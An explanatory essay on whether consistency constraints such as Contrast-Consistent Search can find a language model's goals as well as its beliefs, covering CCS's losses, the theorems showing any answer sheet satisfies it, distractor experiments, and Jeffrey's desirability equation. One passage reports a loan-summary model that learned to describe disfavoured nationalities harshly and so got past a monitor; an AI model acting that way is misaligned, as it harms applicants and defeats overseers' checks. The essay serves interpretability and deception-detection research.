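# Whether consistency constraints can identify an AI system's goals as well as its beliefs

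## Beliefs, goals and the search for them without an answer key

A consistency constraint is a rule about how a system's beliefs or preferences must fit together. In logic, for example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In 2022 researchers used this rule to build Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that looks inside a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) for a signal that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation. They treated the signal as a guide to what the model believes, and they searched for it without using any information about which statements were true. A similar rule might help find an AI system's goals.

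Researchers have done much less work on identifying an AI system's goals than its beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) notes that attempts to read attitudes out of AI systems have mostly ignored every attitude except, sometimes, belief and knowledge. He thinks safety requires identifying other attitudes too, including goals. A system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from a system whose goal is war, and a tool that only detects the thought of war cannot distinguish the two.

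### Why nobody holds the labels

Training shapes what a model says when asked about its beliefs or goals, so its answers may not be accurate. Developers commonly train models on ratings, and raters, whether human or automated, reward what looks right to them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that such training can unintentionally teach a model to appear convincing to the automated rater that supplies its reward. Answers about goals face the same pressure. Most raters would approve of "I want to be helpful", whether or not it describes anything that drives the model's behaviour.

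Researchers can also look inside the model, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier or scoring function trained on a network's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output). Ordinary probes need labels. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. They had labels because they knew the true position at every move. They also checked the result by editing the activations so that a black piece read as white, and the network's moves changed accordingly.

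To do the same for goals, someone would need cases in which the system definitely wants a certain thing and cases in which it definitely doesn't. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this difficulty with deception. They argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

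One case that Smith and colleagues discuss, from Farquhar and colleagues (2025), involves a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal something, or it may have picked up a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities, with no further purpose. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex because the training was so narrow, but they say that settling the matter would take further investigation. Until then, "wants to fool the monitor" is a guess and can't be used as a label.

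Beliefs are hard to label too, but a capable model's beliefs about easy factual matters probably agree with the facts most of the time, so a tester can check a belief probe against an encyclopedia. This check is imperfect because the model's beliefs can differ from the facts. Goals lack even an imperfect check of this kind, because no reference work lists a given system's goals.

An animal's goals and beliefs are easier to identify than a language model's. Smith and colleagues observe that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about most animals' drives. Someone who has guessed the drive can then infer the animal's beliefs from its behaviour. Researchers still dispute what drives language models have, if they have any. One candidate is reducing training loss, the error score that training lowers. Smith and colleagues compare this to the idea that every animal aims to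 maximise its genetic fitness, which is true in a sense, although no animal thinks about fitness.

Philosophers worked on the general problem long before language models existed. In 1974 David Lewis imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and having to work out from that what he believes, wants and means. In a version Donald Davidson had set out the year before, the interpreter could use only the person's behaviour. Lewis conceded that his own version was not a real-life task, since nobody has that sort of knowledge of a human brain. Chalmers argues that it is much closer to a real-life task for AI systems, because researchers can inspect nearly all of a network's structure, weights and activations. But even with all the physical facts, Karl's interpreter still needed principles for inferring beliefs and desires from them. Rules of consistency and rationality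 are the obvious candidates.

### What makes something a belief or a goal

Believing something, in the usual philosophical sense, means taking it to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), many philosophers add that a belief must be available for drawing inferences and for working out how to get what one wants. According to the encyclopedia's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about.

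The word "believes" matters in that definition because without it, people would desire whatever they are disposed to bring about, which would imply that someone with a stutter desires to stutter. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to judgments about what is good, to attention or to learning. The action-based theory is the easiest to apply to a machine because it requires no assumption about feelings.

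Beliefs and desires show up in behaviour only in combination. A person who expects rain will take an umbrella if she also thinks it will keep her dry and wants to stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting wet may expect rain just as firmly and leave the umbrella at home. Smith and colleagues describe a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two lets an observer make a reasonable guess at the third. With a language model, the observer often has only the actions.

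The clearest difference between beliefs and desires is that a belief is at fault when it fails to match the world, whereas a desire is merely unsatisfied. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarises. A shopper goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If both lists include butter but the basket holds margarine, the detective has made a mistake and should correct his list, while the shopper should keep his list and change what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this difference direction of fit.

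Even a thermostat illustrates the difference between beliefs and goals. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees while having 70 degrees as its goal. If the room is really at 65, the reading of 60 is wrong and the sensor needs repair. The setting of 70 also differs from the room's temperature, but it isn't an error, because the heating is meant to close that gap.

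Philosophers disagree about what the metaphor of fit literally means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire reports little sign of a consensus. On one proposal, beliefs ought to conform to the world, and the world ought to conform to desires. On another, the relation is causal, so the world tends to produce true beliefs, and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. The causal reading seems more convenient for studying machines because an engineer can test it without first deciding what ought to be the case.

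On either reading, direction of fit makes it hard to adapt a method for finding beliefs to finding goals. True beliefs can't contradict one another because they all match the same world, so a search for beliefs can look for consistency. Desires don't have to match the world, so two people can want opposite results from the same election without either being mistaken. If there is a structure that marks out goals, it has to come from how a system's preferences relate to each other or to its choices.

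Some readers will doubt that an AI system has beliefs or desires. Functionalism, the view that mental states are whatever plays the right role, doesn't settle this until someone specifies the role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) can qualify if the role consists only of dispositions to behave and reason, but may not if it has to match human psychology. Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief or desire to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. That is enough here, where "goal" means only whatever a system directs its behaviour at.

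### Three ways to write a goal down

Researchers usually turn the loose notion of a goal into one of three mathematical objects.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, possibly with ties. In the standard treatment, it is complete, meaning any two outcomes can be compared, and transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

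A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In an ordinal utility function only the order of the numbers is meaningful, while in a cardinal one the relative sizes of the gaps between them also show how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another.

A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions as they occur, and researchers model the agent as maximising the sum of those numbers over the long run. A cleaning robot might earn one point for every tidy room and lose five for every broken vase.

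Suppose an automated travel agent ranks three holiday destinations, with Amsterdam the worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff the best (an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, 2015). This ranking is its preference ordering. Any three increasing numbers, such as 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 500, can serve as an ordinal utility function for it.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to measure how far apart options are in utility. In our example, we offer the system a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the system is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the chance is 3/4. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, the gamble is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4 on average, so Bangkok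 must also be worth 3/4. The method assumes that the system values a gamble at the average utility of its prizes.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, the same indifference puts Bangkok at 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and both sets of numbers give the same ranking of all possible gambles, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same ranking of two days by warmth.

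### What a constraint would have to do

Identifying a goal means narrowing the candidates down to one, ignoring differences that don't affect any decision. For example, utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 lead to the same decisions as utilities of 1, 4 and 5. Decision theorists say that such utilities are unique only up to positive linear transformation, meaning that one may multiply them all by a positive number and add a constant.

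Other differences matter only for some purposes. If Bangkok had come out at 1/4, the ranking of the three cities would be the same, and someone who only wanted to predict choices between guaranteed holidays could ignore the change. But a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff is worth 1/2, so a system that values Bangkok at 3/4 would choose Bangkok over the toss, while one that values it at 1/4 would choose the toss. Reversing the whole ranking matters for every purpose, because it swaps the best outcome with the worst.

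There may also be a limit to how precisely anyone can identify an attitude. Smith and colleagues give the example of a man who arrives at his office and says he has left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in his coat pocket. Several descriptions of his belief would predict his behaviour equally well, and there may be no deeper fact about which is correct. The same could be true of goals. If two attributed goals would never lead to different behaviour in any situation that anyone cares about, failing to choose between them matters little.

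Any rule that someone proposes for finding goals can then face three questions:

1. Does the target obey the rule?
2. Does little else obey it?
3. Can anyone tell the remaining candidates apart without labels?

Suppose a researcher doesn't know how the travel agent ranks destinations. She searches its activations for a way to give each destination a numerical score, requiring only that the resulting ranking be transitive.

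The target might not satisfy even this constraint. The system might compare Amsterdam with Bangkok on price, Bangkok with Cardiff on weather, and Cardiff with Amsterdam on flight time. Its preferences could then be circular, and the researcher would be looking for a single ranking that the system doesn't have.

If the network does contain a preference ranking, many other scores in it will pass the same test. Any numerical score is transitive because numbers are ordered, so scores for population and distance from the equator would pass too. The system's ranking of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff is also alphabetical, so a score that tracked only the first letter of each name would reproduce it exactly without having anything to do with what the system wants.

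Three destinations can be ranked in six ways without ties. All six rankings are transitive, and the rule gives no reason to favour one over another, not even the correct ranking over its reverse. If the researcher learned from a single label that the system prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, only three of the six would remain.

She could try to do without the label by watching what the system books and assuming that it books whatever it prefers. That replaces the label with an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which can fail. A system that books Cardiff may like Cardiff best, or it may want sunshine most and wrongly believe that Cardiff is sunny.

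## How negation consistency is used to find what a model believes

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS, a way to answer yes-no questions using only a language model's activations, regardless of what the model would say. They reasoned that a model that imitates human writing may repeat human mistakes, even if something inside it distinguishes those mistakes from facts.

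CCS looks for truth in a network's activations using negation consistency, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. Its designers expected few features other than truth to obey this rule, where a feature is any property of a text that the activations encode. Much of the later argument about CCS is over whether they were right.

### From a question to a probability

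CCS starts with each question written twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. Without altering the model, the researchers run it on both texts and record its activations at the last token (the final word or piece of a word).

The two recordings come from texts that differ in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. Only the truth is of interest, so CCS normalises the activations to try to remove the effect of the final word. It averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. If some activation runs 3 units higher whenever a text ends in "Yes", the subtraction removes those 3 units. It keeps whatever varies from question to question, including whether "Yes" is the right answer.

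CCS then trains a linear probe. The probe multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05. Burns and colleagues interpret the output as the probability that the text is true, written p(yes) for the "Yes" text and p(no) for the "No" text.

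Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. For each pair the loss is the sum of two parts:

consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

CCS averages this sum over all the pairs. Here is how five possible probes would fare on the question about cats:

| Probe | p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
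|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Degenerate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistent, accepts both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Inconsistent, rejects both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |
| Reversed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The consistency loss isn't enough on its own, because a degenerate probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies the negation rule perfectly but carries no information. The confidence loss penalises that probe, but a probe could minimise the confidence loss by giving both answers a probability of 0, so CCS needs both losses.

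The trained probe answers a new question by averaging its two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, ½[p(yes) + (1 − p(no))]. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.3, the average is 0.8, which counts as a "Yes" because it is above 0.5.

### How well it worked in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Their ten datasets included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. Each was split equally between two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

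The main comparison was with calibrated zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly, without worked examples, and then shifting the threshold so that half of its answers fall on each side. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the direct answers. These averages exclude T0, a model whose training included nine of the ten datasets. The direct answers did much better than CCS on T0 (90.5% against 77.6%) and slightly better on RoBERTa. CCS had its biggest advantage on T5 (71.5% against 58.8%). A probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS didn't recover.

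The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with a string of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse simply because the prompt was unusual, and the result is not clear evidence that the model "knew better" than its answers.

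### Which group is the true one

In the table, the good probe and the reversed probe have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't show which group is true. To evaluate CCS, Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups against the correct answers in each test set and kept the better score. This makes only one binary choice per test set, but it uses the answer key and means that CCS could never score below 50%.

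"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" describes, in an appendix, a way to tell which group is true without labels, provided the model can also evaluate statements joined by "and" or "or". Suppose CCS puts "cats are mammals" in group A and "22 + 59 = 237" in group B. If the groups separate true from false, exactly one of these statements is true. The statement "cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must then be false, because one of its parts is. If it lands in group B, then B is the false group and "cats are mammals" is true. The "or" version must be true, so as a cross-check, it should then land in group A.

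Burns and colleagues say this could be done in principle, but their reported accuracies don't rely on it. The test also assumes that the two groups differ in truth. If they differ in something else, the combined statement will still fall into one of them, and the researcher will label the groups "true" and "false" anyway.

### Any set of answers will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the groups could differ in anything at all. Take any property that divides questions into two kinds, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions of one kind and 0 for the other. Now imagine a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its losses are:

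consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0, since one of the two is always 0

A loss can't go below zero, so this probe is optimal, and its averaged answer is simply h. This is their Theorem 1. A probe that counts letters does exactly as well on the CCS loss as one that is right about everything. (A sigmoid never quite outputs 0 or 1, but it can get as close as one likes.)

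The proof is short because the loss only compares the two halves of a pair. It requires one answer to each question to be accepted and the other rejected, but either can be the accepted one. If N questions are independent, meaning that no answer to one settles the answer to another, there are 2^N ways to answer them, all consistent. Ten questions allow 1,024. Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions from most of their datasets, and 2^600 is roughly 4 × 10^180.

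Adding rules for "and" and "or" doesn't reduce the number of consistent sets of answers. Any answers to the N questions determine the truth value of every compound statement built from them, and the resulting set is consistent. The conjunction test catches a probe that reverses every answer, including those for compound statements, because it would label some "and" statements true while labeling one of their parts false. But someone who is wrong about cats and arithmetic can still pass the test by combining their wrong answers correctly.

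Asking logically related questions rules out some combinations of answers. For example, if cats are mammals, it is inconsistent to answer that Rex is a cat but not a mammal, which eliminates one of the four possible combinations. A coherent set of false beliefs would still pass every such consistency check. Knowing the answer to a single question helps much more, because it halves the number of remaining combinations whatever the other questions are.

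Real probes don't reach a loss of exactly zero, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers imperfect ones. They first changed the confidence loss, which had penalised hesitation less when the outputs were low, to the square of the smallest of p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no). With this correction, the loss stays the same if both of a probe's outputs are replaced with 1 minus their value on any set of questions. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a consistency loss of 0.01 and a corrected confidence loss of 0.01. Flipping them to 0.1 and 0.8 gives the same two losses, but the averaged answer goes from 0.85 ("Yes") to 0.15 ("No"). By choosing which questions to flip, one can turn any probe into a probe for any answer sheet with the same loss.

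Both theorems are about which probes could exist. As the researchers acknowledge, neither shows that training would find a letter-counting probe, or that a linear probe could express one. Restricting the method to linear probes may not rule out much on the training questions, though, because a linear probe can usually fit almost any labels when a network has more activations than there are training texts. The probe that training finds will then depend mostly on which features stand out in the activations, but also on the prompt, the model and the training procedure.

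### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding distractions to the texts. They used three models, the largest being Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, and trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each experiment. For comparison, they ran two standard methods on the difference between the two halves of each pair: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters.

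In one experiment, Chinchilla processed film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones in the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. PCA and k-means instead sorted the prompts by which word had been added, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

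Both halves of a pair end in the same extra word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both the same output, and its consistency loss would be high. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how the word can still influence the probe. A network may encode combinations of features as well as the features themselves. For example, a signal could be +1 for texts ending "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. This signal takes opposite values on the two halves of any pair, so it passes the negation test. Normalisation subtracts the average of all the "positive" texts, but this doesn't remove the signal, because half of those texts have the value +1 and half −1, so their average is already zero.

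Farquhar and colleagues then tried a more natural test than ending film reviews with "Banana". They told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" before the model's own verdict. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the reviews' sentiment poorly. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the effect was as clear.

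The researchers' data fit two explanations. CCS may have found Alice's beliefs, or, as the researchers point out, the probe may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the final verdict.

Another experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, giving a wrong answer whenever the right one was "company". On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes answered as Alice would have, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting points. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

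### Whether truth stands out anyway

None of this refutes a more modest defence of CCS, which is that training could still tend to find truth because it is prominent in the activations, even if the loss does not single it out. Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others with quite different questions, and probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same data. CCS also needed few examples, sometimes only one contrast pair, although the results varied a lot between datasets.

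PCA on the differences between the halves of each pair uses no explicit consistency rule, yet it scored 70.1% in their tests, only about a percentage point below CCS. On the prominence view, this is encouraging because it implies that truth is close to the most conspicuous difference between the two texts. Farquhar and colleagues take it as a sign that the consistency rule contributes little. They found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

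A calculation by Laurito and colleagues suggests why the two methods behave so similarly. Let X and Y be the values of some feature on the "Yes" text and the "No" text. Normalisation makes the average of each zero, so the variance of the difference X − Y, which is the quantity PCA maximises, equals

average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × (average of X × Y)

The first two terms are large when the feature takes strong values, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which the consistency loss rewards. If X is always +1 or −1 and Y is its opposite, the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If Y equals X, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Searching for a consistent feature is therefore nearly the same as searching for a prominent difference within contrast pairs. The search probably works mainly because the pairs hold everything fixed except the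 answer.

So CCS may well find truth when nothing else in the data stands out as much, but a researcher can't count on noticing what else is there. She would spot the word "Banana" and might miss a pattern in how the questions were worded. Burns and colleagues name another condition that is hard to check. The model must be able to evaluate whether the text is true, and must actually do so as it processes the text.

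According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns offers a different defence in a separate essay, arguing that a network contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own, and would satisfy rules for negation, "and" and "or" equally well. They concede that they tested only existing methods and that a future one might use some further property of knowledge.

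### Later versions of CCS

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractions before training the probe. They average the two halves of each pair, which cancels whatever distinguishes the true answer from the false one and leaves what the halves share, such as "Banana". They then group similar pairs and normalise each group separately. In the banana group, the distracting combined signal is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the group's averages removes it.

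On the model Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% on film reviews with random words added, and from 56% to 77% when Alice gave an opinion. PCA's accuracy rose from 51% to 81% with the random words but barely changed with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions generally did less harm to ordinary CCS than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they couldn't reproduce the anti-capitalist result on any of the three models they tried. How easily CCS fails evidently depends on the model.

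Their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it attributes to someone else, and they don't claim that it does. If Alice's views were the only thing in the data that behaved like truth, cleaner activations would make her views easier to find.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use the consistency rule to test the probe itself. They pair a harmful statement with a safe one, often by adding "not", and write each statement once with "Yes" and once with "No". A trained CCS probe therefore gives four scores for every pair. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is the product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. For example, "Yes" scores of 0.85 and 0.88 with "No" scores of 0.15 and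 0.12 give an index of about 0.77. "Yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14 with "No" scores of 0.08 and 0.86 give about 0.20.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also replaced "not" with a meaningless string of letters to test whether the scores depended on the negation or just on having an extra word. The scores got worse for the models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, as expected if those models were processing the negation. The scores did not drop for models that had not separated the statements robustly.

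The index doesn't show which of the two statements a model favours. It stays at 0.20 if the scores for the harmful and safe statements are swapped. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore list a "harm-aligned" pattern as one of the coherent possibilities. In this pattern, a model consistently accepts the harmful statements and rejects the safe ones. Someone must already know which statements are harmful to find out which pattern a model has.

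### What the checkable facts contribute

Burns and colleagues could tell that CCS had found something related to truth because their datasets came with answers. Coin tosses would almost never match 71% of several hundred answers, so the score is real evidence, whereas the low loss alone would not have been. Known answers also showed that the banana probes were not tracking truth.

Even the choice of prompt can depend on knowing the facts. Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, CCS did poorly with a plain prompt but better when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. Laurito and colleagues saw the same pattern on Mistral-7B with a similar dataset, where CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor.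 A probe trained with labels scored 81% with either prompt, so the information was present in both cases. Without the answers, a researcher would have had no good reason, from the CCS loss or otherwise, to prefer the professor prompt.

To identify a model's beliefs, consistency has to be combined with contrast pairs that make truth stand out and with the assumption that the model mostly believes the truth about the test questions. That assumption is reasonable for questions such as whether a film review is favourable, and it rules out nearly all of the 2^N answer sheets. But it can't distinguish the model's beliefs from those of a simulated expert who agrees with the model on every question anyone has checked. A similar search for goals would need a substitute for this assumption.

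## Whether wanting obeys a rule for negation

CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Desire doesn't follow such a simple rule. A person on a diet can want a slice of cake and also want not to have it, and she doesn't contradict herself by wanting both.

Not wanting something is different from wanting not to have it. "She wants the cake" and "she doesn't want the cake" are a statement and its negation, so exactly one is true. But "she wants the cake" and "she wants not to have the cake" can both be true, and both are false if she doesn't care either way. A researcher could apply CCS to the statement "this system wants to stay switched on", but would at best learn what the model believes about the system's wants. To find the wants themselves, the researcher would need a rule that connects wanting something with wanting its opposite.

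### How desires conflict

In *Problems of the Self*, which includes his essay "Ethical Consistency" (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams compares conflicts of desire with conflicts of belief. One of his examples is a man who believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and also that this person is a Conservative. The two beliefs are logically consistent, and they conflict only because no Conservative in fact became a minister that month.

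Williams thought that most conflicts between desires, leaving moral ones aside, also depend on how the world happens to be. A thirsty man in a comfortable chair, with his drinks elsewhere, might say that he wants to stay seated and wants to get up. He wants to get up only to get a drink, so he doesn't really want something and its opposite, even though it sounds that way. If someone brought him a drink, he could have everything he wanted.

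The cake is a harder case because no situation would give the dieter both things she wants. But the attraction and the aversion usually come from different features of the object. A cake without the calories would end the conflict by removing her reason for avoiding it. Williams's limiting case is ambivalence, in which the same features both attract and repel someone.

Beliefs and desires differ most in what happens once a person notices a conflict. Someone who discovers that two of their beliefs can't both be true tends to hold at least one of them less strongly, because believing something means believing it's true. But learning that they can't have both of two things they want doesn't in itself make either less attractive.

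The difference persists after a decision. Someone who decides that a belief is false normally no longer has it. A desire that someone decides against may return as a desire for something similar, or as regret. People can also regret losing a belief, as in Williams's example of a father who finally has to accept that his son did not survive a shipwreck. But the father's regret comes from having wanted the belief to be true.

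A method that assumed nobody could want both a thing and its opposite would therefore miss some real desires. The assumption is safer if "wants" means "prefers overall". Once the dieter has weighed taste against health, she can't prefer having the cake to not having it and also prefer the reverse. This is a negation rule for preference, but it has the same weakness as the rule for belief, because it allows her to prefer either option. With N unrelated choices and no ties, the rule again permits 2^N patterns of preference.

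### Jeffrey's averaging equation

The closest numerical analogue comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. Jeffrey assigned each proposition A a desirability, Des(A), which is often explained as its news value, or how much the agent would welcome learning that A is true. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, sets out the central equation. If A and B can't both be true, then

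Des(A or B) = P(A | A or B) × Des(A) + P(B | A or B) × Des(B)

Here P(A | A or B) is the probability of A given that A or B is true. Suppose a raffle prize is either a bicycle, worth 10, or a book, worth 2, and the book is three times as likely. Winning a prize is then worth 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 2 = 4.

Now let B be "not-A". "A or not-A" is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever happens. Its probability is 1, so taking it as given leaves the other probabilities unchanged:

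Des(A or not-A) = P(A) × Des(A) + P(not-A) × Des(not-A)

Jeffrey set the desirability of a tautology at 0, because learning something that was bound to be true is no news. This gives a negation rule for desirability:

P(A) × Des(A) + P(not-A) × Des(not-A) = 0

Suppose an applicant thinks she has a 0.2 chance of a job offer, and the offer has a desirability of 8. The first term is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the second must be −1.6. Rejection has a probability of 0.8, so its desirability is −1.6/0.8 = −2, which makes it only mildly bad news because she already expected it.

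If a friend's encouragement raises her estimate of the probability of an offer to 0.9, and the gap of 10 between the two outcomes stays the same, the value of the offer falls to 1 and the value of rejection falls to −9. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) defend this feature of the theory in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*. They observe that someone almost certain to survive the day wouldn't be excited to learn that she will, but would be devastated to learn that she won't.

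The opposite signs depend partly on the choice of zero. Adding 10 to every desirability in the original example changes no preference, but gives 18 for the offer, 8 for rejection and 10 for the tautology. On any scale, the tautology lies between A and not-A or ties with both.

### What passes the rule

Checking beliefs for negation consistency requires only the probabilities of a statement and its negation. Checking an agent's desirabilities with Jeffrey's rule requires her probabilities as well. Without them, almost any pair of scores with opposite signs could satisfy the rule. Scores of 8 for A and −2 for not-A satisfy it if P(A) is 0.2, and scores of 3 and −3 satisfy it if P(A) is 0.5.

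Scores for related statements constrain one another a little more. If exactly one of three candidates will get a job, for example, the probabilities that the scores imply must add up to 1. But checking these probabilities against the system's actual beliefs requires finding those beliefs first, which raises all the difficulties that CCS has. Hájek and Pettit (2004) also note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that several probability functions can represent the same agent equally well.

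Even if the researcher knows all the probabilities, the rule doesn't narrow down what the agent values. We can divide the possibilities into "worlds", each specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. Schwarz explains that the desirability of A is the average value of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by their probabilities given A. The table gives four possible sets of values for four worlds, which differ in whether the applicant gets the offer and whether it rains tomorrow.

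| World | Probability | Wants the job | Wants rain | Dice rolls | Wants to be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, rain | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | −0.6 | −7 |
| Offer, no rain | 0.1 | 9 | −5 | −2.6 | −9 |
| No offer, rain | 0.4 | −3 | 5 | 2.4 | 3 |
| No offer, no rain | 0.4 | −1 | −5 | −1.6 | 1 |
| **Des(offer)** | | 8 | 0 | −1.6 | −8 |
| **Des(no offer)** | | −2 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

The dice column comes from rolls of 3, 1, 6 and 2. Their average, weighted by the probabilities of the worlds, is 3.6, and subtracting 3.6 from each roll gives the values in the table. All four columns obey the rule. For the dice, 0.2 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32 + 0.32 = 0.

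This works for any starting numbers. P(A) × Des(A) is the sum of value times probability over the worlds where A is true, and P(not-A) × Des(not-A) is the same sum over all the other worlds. Their sum is the mean value of all the worlds, which is 0 after the subtraction. Since subtracting the mean only moves the zero point, the rule doesn't exclude any set of values for the worlds.

A researcher could use the rule to reject signals in a network whose scores don't average in the right way, but many quantities unrelated to desire also average that way. Suppose a weather model forecasts 13 mm of rain if a storm arrives and 3 mm if it doesn't, and gives the storm a probability of 0.2. Its overall forecast is 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5 mm. The storm then scores 13 − 5 = 8 and its absence scores 3 − 5 = −2, the same as the job offer and the rejection. A signal for expected rainfall would therefore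 pass the test, even in a system that had no preference about the weather.

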